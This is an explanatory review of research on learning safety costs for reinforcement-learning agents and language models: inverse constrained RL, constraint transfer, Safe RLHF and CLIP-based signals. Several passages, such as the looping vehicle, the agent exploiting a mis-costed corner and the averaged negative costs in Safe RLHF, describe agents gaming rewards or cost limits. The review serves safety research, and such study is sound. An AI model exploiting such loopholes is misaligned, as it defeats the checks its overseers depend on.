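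Ray's point applies to harms that the cost function covers. An agent that learned from a single collision could avoid most of the 250,000 unsafe steps in a typical run, but it could still break the vase in Goal1 every episode, because breaking it produces no cost to learn from.

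## Can the costs be learned instead of written down?

Ray and colleagues conjectured that splitting instructions into "do" and "don't" makes the safety part easier to learn, and that a learned cost carries over to new tasks better than a learned reward, but they tested neither idea. Other researchers have since tried to learn costs from demonstrations, human ratings and another model's scores.

### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

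Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) takes recordings of an expert and looks for a reward function that the expert's behaviour would maximise. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, so the recordings alone can't determine which one is correct.

Inverse constrained RL starts from a reward the designer knows and looks for constraints that explain why the expert doesn't earn more of it. If the expert drives around a patch of floor when the straight line would be quicker, the patch is probably unsafe. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) used this reasoning in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, a year before Safety Gym. Their method generates trajectories that do the task better than the demonstrated one, assumes they are unsafe, and looks for a forbidden region that would rule them out. They also tried to learn constraints that several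 tasks share.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the reasoning into probabilities. They assume that the expert usually picks good trajectories but sometimes picks worse ones:

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

Here ξ is a trajectory, R(ξ) is its return, and Z is the sum of e^R over every permitted trajectory. A new constraint removes trajectories from Z, which makes the remaining ones more likely. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations therefore removes the most probability without removing any of the expert's trajectories.

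Suppose a robot has three routes to its goal. With no constraints, an expert would take the straight line 60% of the time, a left detour 30% and a right detour 10%. In ten demonstrations, the expert always takes the left detour.

| Forbidden routes | Probability of the left detour | Probability of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.0006% |
| Straight line | 75% | 5.6% |
| Straight line and right detour | 100% | 100% |

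The strictest explanation fits best, although there may be nothing wrong with the right-hand detour. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the algorithm can forbid any combination of states and actions, the best fit always forbids everything the expert didn't do.

To avoid this, their algorithm adds one constraint at a time, choosing whichever removes the most remaining probability. It stops when the next constraint would reduce the KL divergence between the observed and predicted trajectories by less than a threshold. In the example, forbidding the straight line reduces the divergence by 0.92, and forbidding the right detour reduces it by another 0.29. The algorithm would forbid both at a threshold of 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry used, but only the straight line at 0.5. They could see that 0.1 worked well in their main experiment because they knew the true constraints. A designer trying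 to discover the constraints can't check her threshold this way.

That experiment used 100 demonstrations in a 9-by-9 grid. The algorithm found most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the expert had no reason to make that move. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly forbade three others.

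The missed ban is a problem for transfer because a new task with the goal on the left would give the agent an incentive to make the move that the learned constraints fail to forbid.

### Training a cost network

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a finite list of states and a model of how actions change them. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removed both requirements by training a neural network ζ(s, a) that outputs a number near 1 for permitted behaviour and near 0 for forbidden behaviour. The learned cost is 1 − ζ. In outline, their method repeats three steps:

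1. Train a policy on the known reward, using PPO and a Lagrange multiplier to keep the learned cost under a very small limit.
2. Record what this policy does.
3. Adjust the network to raise ζ on the expert's steps and lower it on the policy's steps.

When the policy behaves like the expert, the two adjustments in the third step cancel. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

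A learned constraint can compensate for a bad reward. In one experiment, a vehicle is supposed to drive laps around a track and earns a reward of 3 each time it drives onto a marked tile. Without a constraint, it earns more by moving back and forth over one tile than by driving laps. Given demonstrations of proper laps, the method learned a constraint that made the vehicle drive around the track. In other experiments, a simulated ant and a two-legged "cheetah" learned from demonstrations to stay out of a region behind their starting point, although running backwards was easier.

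Anwar and colleagues then tested transfer by applying the constraint learned with the ant to a point robot with a different reward and to an ant with two disabled legs. Both new agents matched expert performance. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the agents earned less reward than an agent trained with no constraint.

This is good evidence that a learned cost can work for another robot and another task. The case was fairly easy, though, because the constraint was a single straight boundary. Anwar and colleagues also had to retrain the cost network on position alone for the point robot, because the two robots have different sensors and joints. In effect, this limited in advance what the constraint could depend on. All the methods they compared transferred a cost, so the experiment doesn't show that costs transfer better than rewards.

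### Known rewards and several tasks

These methods assume a known reward because, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same demonstrations. An expert who avoids a patch of floor may be obeying a rule, or may get more reward elsewhere. With the reward fixed, researchers usually look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour.

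Separating the task reward from the constraints therefore makes the constraints easier to learn, but only because the designer supplies the task reward. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) relaxes this requirement. Its method needs only a description of the possible kinds of task reward, and splits an overall reward into a part for the task and constraints that apply to any task.

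Even when the reward is known, the learner can't tell whether the expert avoided the right-hand detour because it was unsafe or for no important reason. More demonstrations of the same task may not help much, but demonstrations of other tasks can. If an expert takes that detour on the way to another goal, the detour must be safe. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

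Learning the cost from an expert can be set up as a game between two players. One player chooses a cost function that makes the agent's cost exceed the expert's by as much as possible. The other trains the agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost no higher than the expert's. For a single task, the expert's cost serves as the limit d, so nobody has to choose one.

In one test, a simulated ant walked through a maze on ten tasks, each with a different combination of start and goal. It could pass through the walls, at a cost of 1 for each step inside one. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then combining the ten didn't work either. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks roughly reproduced the maze.

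Kim and colleagues also calculated that guaranteeing recovery of the exact constraint generally takes as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and every expert must be at the limit of what the constraint permits. Scobee and Sastry's small grid, with 81 squares and eight moves, would need 648 experts. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too ambitious and prove a weaker result instead. If there are enough demonstrated tasks, and new tasks come from the same distribution, the agent will be about as safe as the experts on average. The number of tasks in their bound grows with the square of the episode length.

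This supports a narrower form of the transfer conjecture, that a learned cost is likely to transfer to tasks that resemble the ones it was learned from. The maze results, however, come from the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations.

### Is a separate multiplier necessary?

Inverse constrained RL is complicated because it trains three things together: the policy, the multiplier λ and the cost. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the multiplier is often redundant. The agent trains on

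r − λc

If the cost network can represent a function at any scale, it can learn λc (the cost times its Lagrange multiplier) directly. Inverse RL can then learn this single penalty and subtract it from the known reward, without solving a constrained problem in every round.

They tested this on five simulated robots, most with limits on where they could go. Their basic version of inverse RL generally had fewer violations than a Lagrangian method based on the work of Anwar and colleagues, and earned similar or better rewards. An improved version kept separate value networks for reward and cost, periodically reset part of the network, and discouraged the learned cost from penalising the expert's behaviour. It beat the Lagrangian method on reward and violations, and the differences were statistically significant on almost every measure.

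Hugessen and colleagues don't conclude that inverse RL is always better. Their results varied a lot between runs, and some of the gain may come from the different algorithm they used to train the policy. Their method drops the multiplier, but it still receives the task reward and learns only a separate safety cost, so the finding doesn't count against separating reward from cost.

The multiplier becomes useful again when the task changes. In the delivery car example, a cost limit of 25 suits both jobs, but no single penalty does, because the critical penalty was 0.15 when fast driving earned 10 and 0.3 when it earned 16. Suppose an inverse RL method sees experts doing both jobs and learns one penalty for both. If it learns 0.15, the car always drives fast on the better-paid job, and if it learns 0.3, the car always drives slowly on the other.

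Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that there may be no shared penalty that works for two tasks, even if the rewards are known. They also show that ordinary inverse RL, applied to one constrained expert, can fail to find any reward that reliably leads to safe behaviour. Hugessen and colleagues recommend transferring the learned function as a cost and finding a new λ for each task, which avoids the first problem. They argue that nothing is lost in transfer compared with inverse constrained RL, but their main experiments don't test this.

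These results bear more directly on the second conjecture than the ant experiment does. A learned cost can transfer to tasks where a learned penalty can't, because the penalty includes a weighting of cost against reward that suits only the original task.

### A constraint that depends on the robot

A learned constraint may also fail to transfer because the new robot moves differently. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that demonstrations reveal something closer to the backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which the robot can't avoid failure, than to the set of failures themselves, such as hitting a wall. A good driver avoids both the wall and any position from which she could no longer stop, so her driving doesn't show the boundary between the two.

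The tube depends on the car's brakes. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. A constraint learned from demonstrations with this car would forbid being closer than 40 metres to an obstacle at that speed. The same constraint would make a car that can stop in 25 metres too cautious, and it would endanger a car that needs 50 metres by allowing it to be 45 metres away.

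Ray and colleagues expected the rule against striking a person to transfer. That rule describes a failure and applies to any robot. But a robot arm trained on demonstrations may learn something closer to "do not move this fast this near to a human", which is only right for arms that stop as quickly as that one. This problem was probably small for Anwar and colleagues, because their boundary concerned position and a walking robot can stop near it.

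The 2025 paper suggests collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. With cars that need 25, 40 and 50 metres to stop, only the last 25 metres before the wall would be forbidden. This is closer to forbidding only the wall, but still forbids more than that. Each car would then have to work out how early to brake.

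### Learning costs from human ratings

Demonstrations are less useful for language models, because a safe answer to one question gives little information about which other answers would have been harmful. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and RL trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Raters have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single comparison. For example, if someone asks how to make a weapon, a rater may have to choose between a harmless refusal and helpful, full instructions.

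Josef Dai and colleagues separated the two judgements in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Their raters judged separately which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful. They also labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model R, and the harm judgements trained a cost model C. The language model learned to maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit, with a Lagrange multiplier that rose and fell as in Safety Gym.

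The harmful-or-harmless labels are essential. Comparisons alone give an order but no fixed level, so adding 5 to every cost would fit them equally well and would change what a limit means. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the cost model to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost:

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

C₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer and C₂ is the cost of the other. The label s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term orders the two answers by harm, and the other two set zero as the boundary between harmful and harmless answers.

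Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds, with new ratings each time. In their human evaluation, the share of harmful answers fell from about 53% to about 2.5%. They also found that raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and harm separately. This directly supports the conjecture that separating the two makes safety easier to learn, since a model learns more from consistent ratings.

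But a limit of zero is weaker in Safe RLHF than in Safety Gym, where costs are never negative. Harmless answers in Safe RLHF have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Nine answers at −1 and one at +9 average zero, so a model could meet the limit while giving a seriously harmful answer one time in ten. A stricter limit or counting only the positive costs would reduce this risk.

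Harmful-or-harmless labels don't record how harmful an answer is, so they also don't prevent the error that Li and colleagues warned of, in which a cost model underestimates the cost of rare, severe cases.

### Scores from a vision–language model

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers have tried getting safety signals from existing models. In common driving benchmarks, the cost stays at zero until the car hits something. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested whether CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, could warn a simulated car about a collision before it happened.

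They gave CLIP descriptions of good and bad situations, such as a racing car about to crash into a barrier, and added its scores to PPO-Lagrangian in two places. A high score for the good descriptions earned the car a small bonus. The score for the bad descriptions, averaged over each training epoch, entered the update of λ, which responded to

(J_c − d) + η₂(v − τ)

Here v is the average score for the bad descriptions, τ = 0.5 is a reference level, and η₂ is the weight on the new term. The simulator's collision cost stayed in place, so CLIP only supplemented the written cost.

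The table gives the share of test episodes whose cost was more than four times the limit of 25.

| Environment | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet Car-Reach | 13.2% | 12.7% |

CLIP helped in Hard, the hardest driving environment, which had the most traffic and the largest map, but made things worse in the easiest. Some of the improvement may have come from cars that did less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes on Hard had no cost but a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. When Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of agents with the same main settings, the result on Hard differed by 8.2 percentage points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

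The new term had a negligible effect on λ. In a separate racing environment, the average score v was 0.624 and η₂ was 0.01, so the term was 0.01 × 0.124, or about 0.001. This is about the same as lowering the cost limit from 25 to 24.999. Tetteh and Fleming checked 8,572 training epochs from 189 runs and found that the term never changed whether λ should rise or fall. When they recalculated the updates without it, λ changed by at most 0.00036.

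A larger weight wouldn't have fixed this. Tightening the limit by 5 would take an η₂ of about 40, and the designer could get nearly the same result by setting the limit to 20. The deeper problem is that the scores are averaged over an epoch of 20,000 steps, so the average doesn't show whether a high score came before or after a crash. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, even a perfect collision detector couldn't give advance warning if its output were averaged this way.

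CLIP wasn't good at detecting approaching collisions. In the racing environment, its scores were slightly lower on average in the 1 to 40 steps before contact than at other times. This environment can't show whether CLIP made driving safer, because no car completed even one stage of the track, and lower cost mostly meant that the car had travelled less far.

The study therefore provides little evidence for or against OpenAI's conjectures. The bonus was the only part of the design that could have had much effect, and it put the safety signal into the reward instead of a separate cost. A fairer test would use the CLIP score as a cost at each step, where its timing would still matter, and set a separate limit on that cost.

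### What people still have to choose

A learned cost makes the limit harder to set, because the output of a cost network has no natural unit, unlike a count of unsafe steps. Hugessen and colleagues note that their method recovers the same constraint as inverse constrained RL only up to a scaling factor, and doubling every cost makes a limit of 25 twice as strict. Only a limit of zero is unaffected by scaling. This may be why so much of the work uses zero or something close to it. Anwar and colleagues set their limit to a very small value, and Kim and colleagues use zero for new tasks, where there is no expert to supply a limit. A designer who is willing to accept some unsafe steps has to measure how the learned cost relates to real ones, which requires a way to detect them.

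She also has to choose the demonstrators, whose behaviour can reveal a harm she forgot to list. If they always steer around the vase in Goal1, inverse constrained RL can infer that vases matter. But it can just as easily learn their bad habits. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can't learn a constraint that even one demonstration breaks. Hugessen and colleagues' method was more tolerant, keeping violations near zero on the cheetah robot even when 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. A cost model trained on ratings similarly reflects only what its raters consider harmful and can recognise.

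Even with good examples, the cost network will be wrong in places, and training an agent to maximise reward encourages it to exploit those errors. Suppose the network assigns most hazards a cost of 0.9 per step, but hazards in one corner that no demonstrator went near only 0.1. Under a limit of 5, the agent can be in ordinary hazards for about five steps per episode, or in that corner's hazards for 50. If the quickest route to the goal runs through the corner, the agent will learn to take it while its recorded cost stays within the limit.

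Inverse constrained RL can correct this kind of error while it is learning the cost. If the agent starts visiting the corner and the expert never does, the next update raises the cost there. Safe RLHF's repeated rounds do much the same, since people rate the latest model's answers. The correction stops when the designer freezes the cost and gives it to an agent with a new task, which is how OpenAI hoped learned costs would be used. To catch new errors, someone would have to keep demonstrating the new task or checking what the agent does.
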